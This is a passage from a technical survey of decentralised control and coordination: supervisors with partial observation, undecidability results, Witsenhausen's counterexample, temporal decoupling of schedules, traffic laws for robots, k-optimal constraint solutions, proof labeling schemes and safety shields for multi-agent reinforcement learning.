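The message must arrive on time. Suppose *b* happens, and then *a* happens before the report of *b* arrives. Supervisor 1 sees *a*, then receives the report of *b*, and wrongly concludes that *c* is safe. Ricker and Rudie found a similar problem if supervisor 1 asks about *b* only after seeing *a*, because *b* might happen while the question is in transit. They contrast this with a system in which each supervisor has a fact the other lacks and the order does not matter. In that system, the supervisors can communicate at any of several moments, and even a question carries information, because the supervisor that receives it can infer what the other must have seen.

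Sending the message the other way makes the backup example much less sensitive to delay. Supervisor 1 reports that the backup has run, and supervisor 2 disables the update until it receives the report. The sequence *ba*, which the specification allows, can no longer happen, so supervisor 1 can safely leave *c* enabled. The team loses no reward by giving up *ba* if updating first has no value of its own. A late report only delays the update and a lost one prevents it, but a false report would still be dangerous.

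Komenda and Masopust developed a general method for deciding which events to communicate. It adds events to what each supervisor observes until the specification is separable, meaning that a sequence is allowed whenever each supervisor's part of it matches that supervisor's part of some allowed sequence. For sequences, separability corresponds to the joint safe set being a product set. In the backup example, supervisor 1's part of *bac* is *ac* and supervisor 2's part is *b*. The allowed sequence *abc* has the same two parts, so separate checks would allow *bac*. Once supervisor 1 also observes *b*, its part is *bac*, which it can reject.

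Their method then computes each supervisor separately and guarantees co-observability by construction, provided that the local supervisors do not block one another from finishing. The result may still permit less than the best central supervisor, but further conditions on the system guarantee that it permits as much. Such communication matters in their example of a road network, where supervisors that see nothing wrong locally may have to close streets leading to a blocked tunnel.

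Supervisors can also do better by combining their decisions in more elaborate ways than a simple veto, for instance by taking account of how uncertain the others must be. Takai and Kumar (2024), in *Nonexistence of Upper Bound to Inferencing Level in Decentralized Discrete Event Control*, proved that each additional level of such reasoning lets supervisors enforce specifications they could not enforce before. Such reasoning cannot help in the backup example, though, because each supervisor has seen exactly the same things in the safe and unsafe cases.

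How much each observer may report can also matter. In one of Tripakis's examples, observer 1 sees zero, one or two *a*'s, and observer 2 sees whether a *b* follows. Zero or two *a*'s are acceptable if no *b* follows, but only zero is acceptable if one does. Observer 1's report therefore has to distinguish all three counts. A one-bit vote can't do this, so no rule for combining one-bit votes from the two observers is always right, but a longer report from observer 1 would make a correct rule possible.

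### Which questions an algorithm can settle

Testing whether local supervisors lose nothing is often feasible. Finding the best rules when they do lose something is much harder, and some versions of that problem are undecidable. The results concern different questions:

| Question | Can an algorithm always settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can two supervisors permit exactly the allowed sequences? | Yes, in polynomial time |
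| Can any given number of supervisors do so? | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Can two supervisors permit everything in a required set and nothing outside an allowed set? | Yes, but not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| Can they do so while always leaving the system able to finish its task? | No |
| Can two observers tell allowed from forbidden behaviour by pooling their full records afterwards? | No |
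| Can two processors with separate inputs be programmed to satisfy a given temporal specification? | No |

Rudie and Willems found the polynomial-time test for two supervisors in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (1993). It searches for violations of co-observability, each consisting of the true history and one harmless look-alike per supervisor. The test follows all three histories through the specification's state machine, and also follows the true one through the system's state machine. If each machine has 100 states, there are at most 100 million combinations of states to search. Each extra supervisor adds another look-alike and multiplies this maximum by 100, so ten supervisors could require searching 10²⁴ combinations.

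This growth appears hard to avoid. Rohloff and Lafortune (2003), in *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control*, report that testing co-observability is PSPACE-complete when the number of supervisors is unlimited. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but they are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Rudie and Willems point out that even when the test shows that two suitable supervisors exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can construct them in every case. A supervisor may need to track the set of states the system could be in given what it has observed, and a system with 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of states.

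If a specification fails the test, the designer must settle for permitting only part of it. Ricker and Rudie note that there may be no unique largest part that local supervisors can enforce. Similarly, the two-agent example had two equally large safe product sets. A designer can instead name a required set of sequences that the supervisors must permit and a larger set that they may permit. Rohloff and Lafortune explain that an algorithm can determine whether suitable supervisors exist by computing the smallest enforceable set that contains the required set and checking that it stays within the larger set.

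The problem becomes undecidable when the supervisors must also be nonblocking, meaning the system can always still reach a state that counts as finished. Safety alone would be easy to check, since the designer could have the supervisors disable everything in their power and see whether the remaining behaviour was safe. Rohloff and Lafortune describe two independent proofs of undecidability for two supervisors, and one of them, by Tripakis, works even when the required set is empty.

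Tripakis (2001; journal version 2004), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system with two or more observers, whether their pooled complete records always determine if the system's behaviour was allowed. With one observer, an algorithm can decide this by checking whether any allowed behaviour produces the same record as a forbidden one.

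The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle in which the aim is to choose a sequence from a list of word pairs so that the left-hand words, joined together, give the same text as the right-hand words. In the corresponding observation problem, the system repeatedly outputs the name of a pair and then the letters of one of its words. Observer 1 sees only the names, and observer 2 sees only the letters. The system always spells the left-hand words in allowed behaviour and the right-hand words in forbidden behaviour, and an event that neither observer sees marks the difference. Some allowed behaviour therefore looks the same to both observers as some forbidden behaviour exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution, so none can decide the observation problem in general.

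*Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022) connects observation to control by splitting a control problem into one observation problem per controllable event. Each problem is to determine whether the supervisors can jointly tell when that event is allowed. Whether a solution exists is undecidable if the designer may combine the supervisors' decisions in any way. Restricting the designer to the simple veto can reduce capability, but it makes the question decidable.

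Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, considered a broader design problem. The designer is given several processors, the connections between them, and a specification in temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "every request eventually receives an answer". The designer must find a finite-state program for each processor so that together the programs satisfy the specification for every input from the environment. Whether such programs exist is undecidable even for two processors that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate.

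Communication can make such problems decidable again. Tripakis reports that decentralised control is decidable if the controllers exchange messages over a network that delivers every message, in order and within a bounded delay. In *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012), Genest, Gimbert and colleagues let processes exchange everything they know about the past whenever they take part in a shared action, and proved that the control problem is then decidable if the connections between processes contain no cycles. In the worst case, the number of computation steps is still a tower of exponentials as high as the tree of processes, so a tree of height three can require on the order of 2^(2^(2^*n*)) steps.

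Even though the general problem is undecidable, a particular team may still have safe and useful rules that someone can find. If a team runs for a fixed number of steps, with finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many sets of local rules, so a computer could in principle try them all. Designers can also look for conditions that guarantee local supervisors will match a central one, but checking such conditions can be undecidable too. Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved this for two of them in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, even with only five events.

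### How much worse separate controllers can be

The theorems on supervisors mostly show whether local rules can match a central one, not how much they lose. For systems with continuous actions and a numerical cost, Hans Witsenhausen published the classic example of this loss in 1968. It involves two controllers and a number *x*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. Controller 1 sees *x* exactly and can add *u* to it, at a cost of *k*²*u*². Controller 2 sees the sum only through random noise with standard deviation 1 and must guess the sum, at a cost equal to the square of its error.

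If controller 2 also saw *x*, it could report *x* while controller 1 did nothing, and the cost would be zero. Without that information the cost must be above zero, but how far above depends greatly on the kind of rules the controllers use. With the usual test values, *σ* = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the best linear rules, in which each controller multiplies what it sees by a constant, have a cost of 0.96.

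Witsenhausen showed that nonlinear rules can do better than linear ones. Controller 1 can move *x* to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. Controller 2 then only has to distinguish two values, which are far enough apart that noise rarely causes a mistake. This gives an objective value of about 0.40. Later numerical searches found rules that move *x* to one of several levels and reduce the value to about 0.167.

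Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that the ratio of the best linear rules' cost to that of nonlinear rules has no upper limit. With *σ* = 100 and *k* = 0.01, for example, the best linear rules have a cost of 0.9999. If controller 1 instead rounds *x* to the nearest multiple of 10, the average cost of moving it is about 0.0008, and controller 2's rare mistakes add less than 0.0001, so the linear rules' cost is more than 1,000 times as high.

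Rounding works because controller 1 changes the number so that controller 2 can read it despite the noise, which makes the system itself a communication channel. Tripakis observes that supervisors can do something similar by enabling and disabling events that other supervisors can see. An experiment that compares a joint controller with simple separate controllers may therefore greatly exaggerate the unavoidable loss from separation. In Witsenhausen's standard case, the linear rules have a cost of 0.96, and most of that comes from their being linear.

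In the 2000s, Rotkowitz and Lall introduced quadratic invariance, a condition under which this kind of signalling does not make it intractable to find the best linear controllers for a linear system. Let the matrix *G* describe how each action affects each observation, and let *K* now be the matrix that turns observations into actions. *K* must have a zero wherever a controller cannot use an observation. Quadratic invariance holds if, for every permitted *K*, the product *KGK* also has zeros in all those places. Finding the best linear controllers is then a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

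Witsenhausen's example fails the condition because controller 1's action affects what controller 2 sees, but controller 2 cannot see what controller 1 saw. *KGK* therefore has a nonzero entry linking controller 1's observation to controller 2's action, where *K* must have a zero. If controller 1 forwards its observation, *K* may have a nonzero entry there, and the condition holds. In a network, the condition generally holds if messages travel at least as fast as the effects of actions.

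Quadratic invariance makes the best linear controllers easier to find, but it does not imply that they perform well. For example, if no action affects any observation, *G* is zero and the condition always holds, but a controller that has to match a number only its teammate can see will still do no better than guessing.

### When nearby information is enough

A bound on the loss requires assumptions about how strongly the agents affect one another. *On Local Computation for Optimization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Brown, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) derives one for teams in which each agent *i* chooses a number *x*ᵢ. The team minimises the sum of the agents' objective functions *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), subject to linear equations *Ax* = *b* that link their choices. Two agents are neighbours if they appear in the same equation. Each agent collects information from all agents within *k* steps, ignores any equation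 that involves an agent further away, and solves the smaller problem that remains.

Let *x*ᵢ* be agent *i*'s part of the optimal solution and *x*ᵢ^(*k*) its part of the local one. Brown and colleagues prove that

|*x*ᵢ^(*k*) − *x*ᵢ*| ≤ *Cλ*^*k*, with *λ* = (√*κ* − 1)/(√*κ* + 1).

Here *κ* is the largest condition number that a matrix combining the constraints with the curvature of the costs can have. It measures how unevenly the problem responds to changes in different directions, and a problem with a low *κ* is well conditioned. The constant *C* is small if the agents would nearly satisfy the equations even when ignoring them. The error bound shrinks exponentially with distance, but the rate varies widely:

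| Condition number *κ* | *λ* | Steps needed to shrink the bound a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 231 |

The proof shows that ignoring distant equations has the same effect on the local solution as changing the right-hand sides of those equations in the full problem. Such a change affects the agents in the equation most, and its effect shrinks by at least a factor of *λ* with each step away from them, up to a constant. In Brown and colleagues' numerical tests, the bound was close to the actual error for well-conditioned problems and looser for others.

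The theorem assumes that every cost function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. It covers a single decision with equality constraints and bounds the error in the agents' choices. Brown and colleagues explicitly allow those choices to violate the constraints, so the method is not a safety rule by itself. For a cap on the total use of *m* agents, a designer who knew that each agent's error was at most *ε* could keep the team within the cap by reserving *mε* of the capacity. But a cap is an inequality, which the theorem does not cover, so the designer would have to establish that error bound separately.

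This is the only result here that describes weak coupling, in which distant agents have little effect on one another. It is less useful when each constraint involves many agents. If a whole team shares one budget, every agent is every other agent's neighbour, so collecting information from one step away means collecting it from everyone.

When agents must choose between separate options, distant agents can also matter as much as close ones. Suppose 100 robots stand in a line, each must turn left or right, and neighbours must turn in opposite directions. Something outside the team determines which way robot 1 turns, and robot 100 must turn the other way. If robot 100 can't see robot 1, it can't work out which way to turn, even if it sees the surroundings of all 98 robots between them. One bit from robot 1, passed along the line, would be enough for every robot to turn the right way.

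## Distributed constraint problems: schedules, traffic laws and local certificates

The line of robots that must turn in alternating directions is a small distributed constraint problem. Each agent in such a problem sets its own variables, and constraints limit which combinations of values are acceptable. Each robot's only variable is the direction it turns, and each constraint links two neighbours. If all the constraints are strict, the agents only need to find a combination that satisfies them. In a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP), combinations also carry rewards or costs, and the agents look for the combination with the best total. Boerkoel and Durfee explain in *Distributed Reasoning for Multiagent Simple Temporal Problems* (2013) that a DCOP can express a strict constraint as an infinite cost.

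Agents that exchange enough messages can solve such a problem exactly, so they lose no capability compared with a joint check. The DPOP algorithm needs only a linear number of messages, but each can become exponentially large when the constraints are densely interlinked. The agents may also have to negotiate again whenever circumstances change. Rules fixed in advance avoid this, and research on schedules provides some of the clearest measurements of how much capability agents lose by following them.

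### Separate time windows

In a simple temporal problem, every constraint has the form *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *c*, where *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ are the times of two events. Temporal decoupling, which Hunsberger introduced in 2002, replaces the constraints between different agents' events with tighter limits on each agent's own events. Any schedule an agent chooses within its limits is then compatible with any schedules the others choose within theirs. The permitted joint schedules therefore form a product set.

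Suppose one agent loads a truck at time *x* and another drives it away at time *y*. Both times must lie between 0 and 10, and *x* ≤ *y*. On a graph, the valid schedules form a triangle of area 50. A designer can separate the agents by choosing a cut *c*, giving the loader the window [0, *c*] and the driver the window [*c*, 10]. These windows form a rectangle of area *c*(10 − *c*), which is largest at *c* = 5, where it covers only half of the triangle.

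When *n* events must happen in order, the best windows keep *n*!/*n*^*n* of the volume of valid schedules. This is the same share as for an equally divided budget, because the waits between successive events must fit into a fixed total.

The total length of the two windows, however, is always *c* + (10 − *c*) = 10. Wilson, Klos and colleagues proposed measuring flexibility by this total in *Flexibility and Decoupling in the Simple Temporal Problem*. They choose a window for each event so that every combination of times from the windows is valid and the total length is as large as possible. In 2013 they proved that an optimal decoupling loses no flexibility by this measure.

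The result follows almost directly from the definition, because the measure gives every event an independent window even when a single agent controls all the events. Those windows already form a decoupling, so dividing the events among several agents does not reduce the measured flexibility. In the truck example, the whole triangle has a flexibility of 10 under this measure, the same as any of the rectangles inside it.

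Wilson and colleagues had good reason to reject the obvious alternative, which adds up the gaps between each event's earliest and latest possible times. Three events that can each happen at any time between 0 and 5 score 15. They still score 15 if they must happen in order, although that requirement rules out most of the schedules. Mountakis, Klos and Witteveen (2015), in *Temporal Flexibility Revisited*, describe the difference geometrically. The obvious measure adds up the sides of the smallest box that contains all the valid schedules, while Wilson and colleagues' measure uses a box that fits inside the set of valid schedules.

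Huang, Lloyd and colleagues (2018), in *New Perspectives on Flexibility in Simple Temporal Planning*, found a weakness in the newer measure too. Three ordered events between 0 and 5 score 5, and so do three events confined to the windows [0, 3], [3, 4] and [4, 5]. Yet the windows keep only 14% of the volume of valid schedules. Applying several measures to the truck example shows how much they disagree:

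| Measure of flexibility | All valid schedules | Cut at 5 | Cut at 2 | Cut at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of independent windows | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total of earliest-to-latest ranges | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hunsberger's measure, which adds the slack between events | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Area | 50 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| Radius of the largest circle that fits inside | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

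The cut at 5 removes 0%, 15%, 33% or 50% of the flexibility, depending on the measure. Which measure matters depends on how the agents need to use that flexibility. Huang and colleagues argue that area is a poor guide to how well a schedule absorbs delays. They compare two pairs of independent windows that both have an area of 100: one with lengths of 10 and 10, the other with lengths of 50 and 2. If a delay removes one unit from a random window, the equal pair keeps an area of 90, while the unequal pair keeps 74 on average. They therefore propose a measure based on the largest sphere that fits inside the set of valid schedules.

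In simulations, schedules farther from their limits tended to withstand more disturbance. Lee, Ojha and Boerkoel (2019), in *Measuring and Optimizing Durability against Scheduling Disturbances*, generated 30,000 random scheduling problems and repeatedly shifted the times in individual schedules until each schedule broke a constraint. The number of shifts a schedule survived correlated at 0.87 with its distance from the nearest limit. Schedules near the centre survived about 3.4 times as many shifts as randomly chosen ones. If the aim is to absorb small delays, the 15% loss is probably more informative than the 50% loss.

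The position of the cut can matter more for return than any of these measures. If the team wants the truck to leave as early as possible, a cut at 5 delays it by five units, while a cut at 0 causes no delay, even though it keeps none of the area.

*Optimal Decoupling in Linear Constraint Systems* (Witteveen, Wilson and Klos, 2014) extends the approach from schedules to linear constraints in general, and again proposes a measure by which separation loses nothing. When agents share a budget, their ranges have the same total length however the designer divides it, so such a measure does not count any return lost through an unsuitable split.

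Good windows are at least easy to find. For each constraint *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *c*, the designer only has to ensure that the latest permitted *t*ⱼ minus the earliest permitted *t*ᵢ is at most *c*. Maximising the total length is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Mountakis and colleagues reduced the number of steps from the order of *n*⁵ to the order of *n*³. Maximising the area or volume is also tractable, because its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the window lengths, which makes the problem convex. Peeters's hardness result for the largest safe product set depends on constraints with a much less regular structure.

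### Measured losses in larger schedules

Boerkoel and Durfee developed a method that lets agents compute their time windows together without revealing their whole schedules. For each event that involves another agent, the method first picks a time near the middle of the available range, then widens it into a window as far as the constraints allow. In their example, Ann and Bill must start an activity together between 8:00 and 9:30. Ann's next task must start at least an hour after that and by 10:30, and only after Chris finishes a task that ends between 9:30 and 10:00.

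The method sets the shared start to 8:45 and the start of Ann's next task to 10:08. It then lets Chris finish at any time between 9:30 and 10:00, and widens the start of Ann's task to any time between 10:00 and 10:30. It cannot widen the shared start because Ann and Bill must choose exactly the same time, so each can have only one permitted time, like the two agents that had to use the same radio channel.

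Boerkoel and Durfee measured the loss with Hunsberger's rigidity score. The rigidity of a pair of events is 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the slack in the time between them. The overall score is the root mean square over all pairs, so it ranges from 0 for a schedule with no constraints to 1 for a schedule with no choice left.

| Problem | Before decoupling | Boerkoel and Durfee's method | Hunsberger's centralised method |
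|---|---|---|---|
| 25 agents, 50 constraints between them | 0.418 | 0.496 | 0.482 |
| 25 agents, 800 constraints between them | 0.729 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Factory, 16 agents, 80 tasks | 0.274 | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Factory, 16 agents, 560 tasks | 0.119 | 0.855 | 0.706 |

In the largest factory problem, the score before decoupling is the same as if 1.4% of pairs had no slack and the rest had unlimited slack. The equivalent figure is 73% with Boerkoel and Durfee's windows and 50% with Hunsberger's. Before decoupling, the factory's tight final deadline constrained only the longest chain of tasks. Decoupling turned it into many intermediate deadlines, including for tasks that previously had plenty of time to spare.

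These figures may overstate the unavoidable loss, because both methods use rules of thumb. Planken, de Weerdt and Witteveen found a polynomial-time method for optimal decoupling in 2010, but it requires a measure that is linear in the time limits, and rigidity is not linear. Better windows also take more computation. Hunsberger's method took over 10,000 times as much as Boerkoel and Durfee's, and it needed the entire schedule in one place.

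Either/or constraints make the problem harder. For example, two jobs that share a machine can run in either order but cannot overlap. The valid schedules then fall into separate regions, and finding even one valid schedule is NP-hard. In Boerkoel and Durfee's *Decoupling the Multiagent Disjunctive Temporal Problem*, agents commit to separate limits as soon as they find one arrangement that works for all of them. For two agents, this was up to 10,000 times faster than computing every possibility.

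For 64 loosely linked agents, the method took less than a second and kept at least a tenth of the distinct sets of time constraints that each agent could have used. The complete method consistently took more than 100 seconds with only four agents. In these experiments, the loss of flexibility depended on how closely the agents' schedules were linked.

### Wider windows and safety margins

Agents can avoid the loss by coordinating as they choose times. Kong, Lee and Li (2018), in *Multiagent Simple Temporal Problem*, compute for each event a window containing every time that belongs to at least one valid joint schedule. In the truck example, both windows are [0, 10]. The agents cannot choose independently from these windows, but they can take turns, with the others narrowing their windows after each choice. This keeps every valid schedule available but requires a round of messages after each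 choice.

Kong and colleagues also prove that the schedule is valid if every agent picks its earliest time, or if every agent picks its latest. Any weighted average of these two schedules is also valid, because the valid schedules form a convex set. The agents can therefore agree on a single fraction and each go that far through its own window. If the fraction is 0.3, the loader and driver both choose time 3. One number can coordinate a team of any size, but it allows only the schedules on the line segment between the earliest and latest ones.

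Like the lopsided masks in the two-agent example, independent windows may not protect an agent from a teammate's failure. With a cut at 5, the driver may leave at 5 even if the loader runs late and finishes at 7. Unilateral windows would prevent this only by forcing the driver to wait until 10 and the loader to act at 0.

A designer can instead leave a gap between the windows. If the loader has [0, 4] and the driver has [6, 10], the schedule remains safe even if the loader is up to two units late. The gap reduces the total window length from 10 to 8 and the area from 25 to 16, so the designer can directly compare the protection against a specific delay with the freedom lost.

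### Traffic laws

Time windows suit tasks that are known in advance. When agents keep receiving new goals, designers can instead fix general rules of conduct, which *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) calls social laws. A social law gives each agent a mask for each of its own states. A robot's mask might depend on where it is, but not on where the other robots are going.

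Shoham and Tennenholtz define the design problem using a set of focal states for each agent, such as the places where a robot picks up or delivers goods. A law is useful if every agent can make a plan to get from any of its focal states to any other, and the plan is guaranteed to work as long as the other agents obey the law. The agents can then pursue their goals without negotiating, and the designer does not need to know which goals they will have.

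Deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete in their model. A proposed law is much easier to check than to find, because forbidding an action helps some agents and hinders others. A law that keeps one robot out of a corridor lets other robots rely on the corridor being clear, but it may prevent the first robot from reaching its destination. The designer has to find a set of prohibitions that makes every plan reliable while still leaving every agent a plan.

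A simple traffic law for robots on a square grid is to follow one loop through every cell. The robots sweep back and forth along the rows, then return to the start along a reserved column. Every robot must move one cell along the loop at each step, so robots can never collide, and each one eventually reaches every cell. To check that a robot is following the law, an inspector only needs to see its position and its next move.

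On a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, where *n* is even, the law makes the average trip 3*n*/4 times as long. The loop has *n*² cells, so a trip between two different cells chosen at random takes *n*²/2 steps on average, while the direct route averages 2*n*/3. On a ten-by-ten grid, the average trip takes 50 steps instead of about 6.7, and a robot going to the cell just behind it has to take 99.

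This comparison is fair only when the grid is nearly empty, so that direct routes are usually clear. With a robot in every cell, no robot could take a direct route without displacing others, but the loop would still work because all the robots move together. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed a faster law, which lays a coarser network of roads over the grid and lets robots turn where roads meet. If there are few enough robots for the size of the grid, trip length grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*². As with the schedules, much of the loss under the simple law comes from the choice of rule.

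The loop depends on every robot continuing to move. If one breaks down, the robot behind will hit it while obeying the law. Adding a rule that robots must wait when the cell ahead is occupied prevents the collision, but the broken robot then gradually brings the whole loop to a halt. The extra rule also prevents movement when every robot works but every cell is occupied, because no robot has an empty cell ahead.

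### Improvement by small groups

Some teams still negotiate, but only in small groups. *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms* (Bowring, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) points out that finding the best overall solution is often impractical in large or low-bandwidth networks. A solution is *k*-optimal if no group of *k* or fewer agents can increase the team's reward by changing its own choices while all other agents keep theirs.

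Pearce and Tambe (2007), in *Quality Guarantees on K-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, gave the first guarantees on how good such a solution must be. The guarantees depend on which agents the constraints link but not on the particular rewards. If each constraint links two of *n* agents and no reward is negative, a *k*-optimal solution earns at least

(*k* − 1)/(2*n* − *k* − 1)

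of the best possible reward.

A counting argument explains the formula. Suppose ten agents have a solution that no group of three can improve, with a total reward of *R*, and the best possible reward is *R**. There are 120 possible groups of three. If the members of any one group switch to their choices in the best solution while the other seven agents keep their original choices, the reward cannot rise above *R*. The rewards from all 120 such switches therefore add up to at most 120*R*.

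Any given pair of agents is entirely inside eight of the groups, where the constraint between them yields the same reward as in the best solution. The pair is entirely outside 56 groups, where the constraint yields its current reward. In the remaining groups only one of the two agents is inside, and the constraint yields at least zero. The 120 rewards therefore add up to at least 8*R** + 56*R*. Combining this with the upper limit gives 64*R* ≥ 8*R**, so the team earns at least one eighth of the best possible reward.

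The guarantee for ten agents rises slowly with group size, from 6% for pairs to 29% for groups of five and 80% for groups of nine. It is zero for agents that can only improve their choices one at a time. For example, if two agents earn a reward only when both choose 1, and both currently choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone. Zhang and colleagues' learning agents got stuck in a similar way.

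The guarantee is much stronger when connections are sparse. If the agents form a ring and each constraint links two neighbours, the designer only has to count the *n* groups of *k* adjacent agents. Each constraint lies entirely inside *k* − 1 of these groups and entirely outside *n* − *k* − 1. The same argument gives a guarantee of (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of the best reward, provided *k* is smaller than *n*. For groups of three, this is one half, however long the ring is, compared with 1% in a team of 100 where any two agents may share a constraint.

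These guarantees concern reward, not safety. The argument assumes that a constraint earns at least zero when only one of its agents switches, which would be false if a violation had a reward of minus infinity. Treating safety as an ordinary reward doesn't help either, because if each satisfied safety constraint earned one point, a guarantee of one eighth would allow the team to violate seven eighths of them.

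Small-group negotiation can still work alongside masks. If the masks form a safe product set, every joint action the groups try is safe, and the guarantee applies to the best reward available within the masks. Negotiation then recovers part of that reward, but none of the reward that depends on actions the masks exclude.

### Certificates that neighbours can check

Even when a team already has a joint arrangement and only needs to check it, agents that see only their surroundings may be unable to confirm simple properties. Suppose the nodes of a network must confirm that it contains no cycle. In a long cycle, every node sees one neighbour on each side, just as it would in the middle of a long path. Nodes that accept the path must therefore accept the cycle. Seeing ten steps in each direction does not help if the cycle has 30 nodes.

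*Proof Labeling Schemes* (2005), by Amos Korman, Shay Kutten and David Peleg, studies how to overcome this. Someone who knows the whole arrangement gives each node a short label. Each node then compares its label with its neighbours' and accepts or rejects. If the arrangement has the required property, some set of labels must make every node accept. If it does not, at least one node must reject, whatever the labels are.

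Labelling each node with its distance from a chosen root can show that a connected network has no cycle. The root has the label 0. Every other node checks that exactly one neighbour has a label one smaller than its own and that all the others have labels one larger. No labels can make a cycle pass this check, because the node with the largest label on the cycle would have two neighbours with labels no larger than its own, and the check allows only one.

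In a network of 1,000 nodes, each distance takes ten bits. If the nodes need to verify a tree that connects all of them within a larger network, each label must also identify the root, so that several separate trees cannot pass as one. This takes about 20 bits per node if the identifiers are also ten bits long. Other properties need labels of very different sizes:

| Property to verify | Approximate label size per node |
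|---|---|
| The nodes can be split into two groups with no links inside either group | 1 bit |
| The chosen links form a tree that connects every node | Proportional to log *n* |
| That tree is also the cheapest one possible | Proportional to (log *n*)² |
| Any property that a computer can check from a map of the network | Proportional to *n*² |

The size for the cheapest tree assumes that link costs are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of *n*. The last row describes the general method, in which every node gets a complete map of the network and compares it with its neighbours' maps and its own surroundings.

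A certificate does not forbid any acceptable arrangement, so it creates no optimality gap. However, producing the labels requires knowledge of the whole network or a distributed computation that gathers it, and the labels must be replaced when the arrangement changes. The supplier of the labels does not have to be trustworthy, because wrong labels can cause a false alarm but cannot make every node accept a bad arrangement. The prover in communication complexity has the same role, but it sends everyone the same message instead of giving each node its own label.

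The same idea can prevent deadlock, in which robots wait for one another in a circle and none can move. Each robot has a number and may wait only for a robot with a smaller one. In a circle of waiting robots, the numbers would have to keep decreasing all the way round, which is impossible. Each robot needs to check only its own number and that of the robot it is waiting for.

If the designer fixes two robots' numbers in advance, the same robot always has to give way, as with fixed masks in the two-agent example. Issuing new numbers as the robots' tasks change avoids this, as the one-bit signal did.

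Local certificates also depend on the agents that check them. Suppose four robots numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1 wait in a circle, and each should raise an alarm if it is waiting for a robot with a larger number. Robot 1 is waiting for robot 4, so it should raise the alarm. If robot 4 is faulty and displays 0, robot 1 raises no alarm. The faulty robot is now the only one that can detect the problem, because it displays 0 while waiting for robot 3. An outside inspector could still catch the problem by comparing those two numbers, without looking at the rest of the team.

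## Simulated teams with permissions fixed in advance

Time windows and traffic laws show how much choice a team can lose under separate rules. Researchers have measured how much reward it also loses by training simulated teams under a joint check and under separate rules, then comparing their scores. Most of these experiments use two agents that must cross a small grid without colliding.

### Shields divided by region

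ElSayed-Aly and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2021. The computation needed for their central shield grew so quickly with the number of agents that they could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore also divided each map into blocks of three by three cells and gave each block its own shield. A regional shield jointly checks the agents inside its block but has no information about the rest of the team. Wherever two blocks meet, regional shields cause a problem similar to that of per-agent rules.

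An agent crossing a border needs permission from one shield to leave its block and from another to enter the next. If either shield denies it, the agent stays where it is. When one agent is about to cross and another is directly behind it, a central shield can let both move forward together. A regional shield has to make the second agent wait a step, because the neighbouring shield might stop the first agent from leaving its cell.

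Each agent earned 100 for reaching its target, and lost 1 for each move and 10 for hitting a wall. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Map | Steps, central shield | Steps, regional shields | Reward, central shield | Reward, regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.0 | 7.3 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 12.1 | 13.2 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
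| SUNY | 12.0 | 14.0 | 88.44 | 83.77 |
| MIT | 28.4 | 30.0 | 73.94 | 37.96 |

The teams with regional shields took longer on every map, which is consistent with agents waiting at borders. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the learned policies as similar in quality, which is fair for the first three maps. On the MIT map, the regional team lost 36 points but took only 1.6 extra steps, so waiting explains little of the loss. The rest must come from penalties for hitting walls or, if the scores include them, penalties for choosing actions that a shield then replaced.

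The choice of learning method seems to have mattered more than shielding on that map. Without a shield, the same learning method scored 30, while a simpler method scored 77 with no collisions.

Regional shields also worked for four agents, for which a central shield was infeasible. In a task where agents had to swap places with those opposite, unshielded agents collided about 14,400 times during training, while shielded agents never collided. The unshielded agents earned more reward, but without a central shield for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from dividing the safety check by region.

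### Shields that merge when agents meet

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removed the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next *k* steps. When agents come close together, the system computes a single shield for the group, and when they move apart, it splits that shield. An agent following another no longer has to wait at a border, because one shield checks both agents' moves.

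On grid maps with four agents, teams with merging shields earned more reward and took fewer steps than teams with fixed regions. By the end of training, the teams with merging shields were about as fast as teams with no shield. Merging restores the joint check only for agents that are near one another, where separate checks reduce capability the most.

The saving disappears if the whole team gathers in one place, because the shields then merge into a central one. Xiao and colleagues keep the computation manageable by having shields check only *k* steps ahead, but this can be unsafe if *k* is too small. If agents have momentum, a shield that checks three steps ahead could let one reach a speed from which it needs four steps to stop.

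Tests of merging shields on teams of up to 12 in a simulation with continuous movement again produced no collisions. When the shields had to rely on a learned model of how the agents move, the reported safety rate fell below 100% but stayed above 90%.

### Building masks from a central shield

Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method goes further and gives each agent its own mask for every situation the central shield covers.

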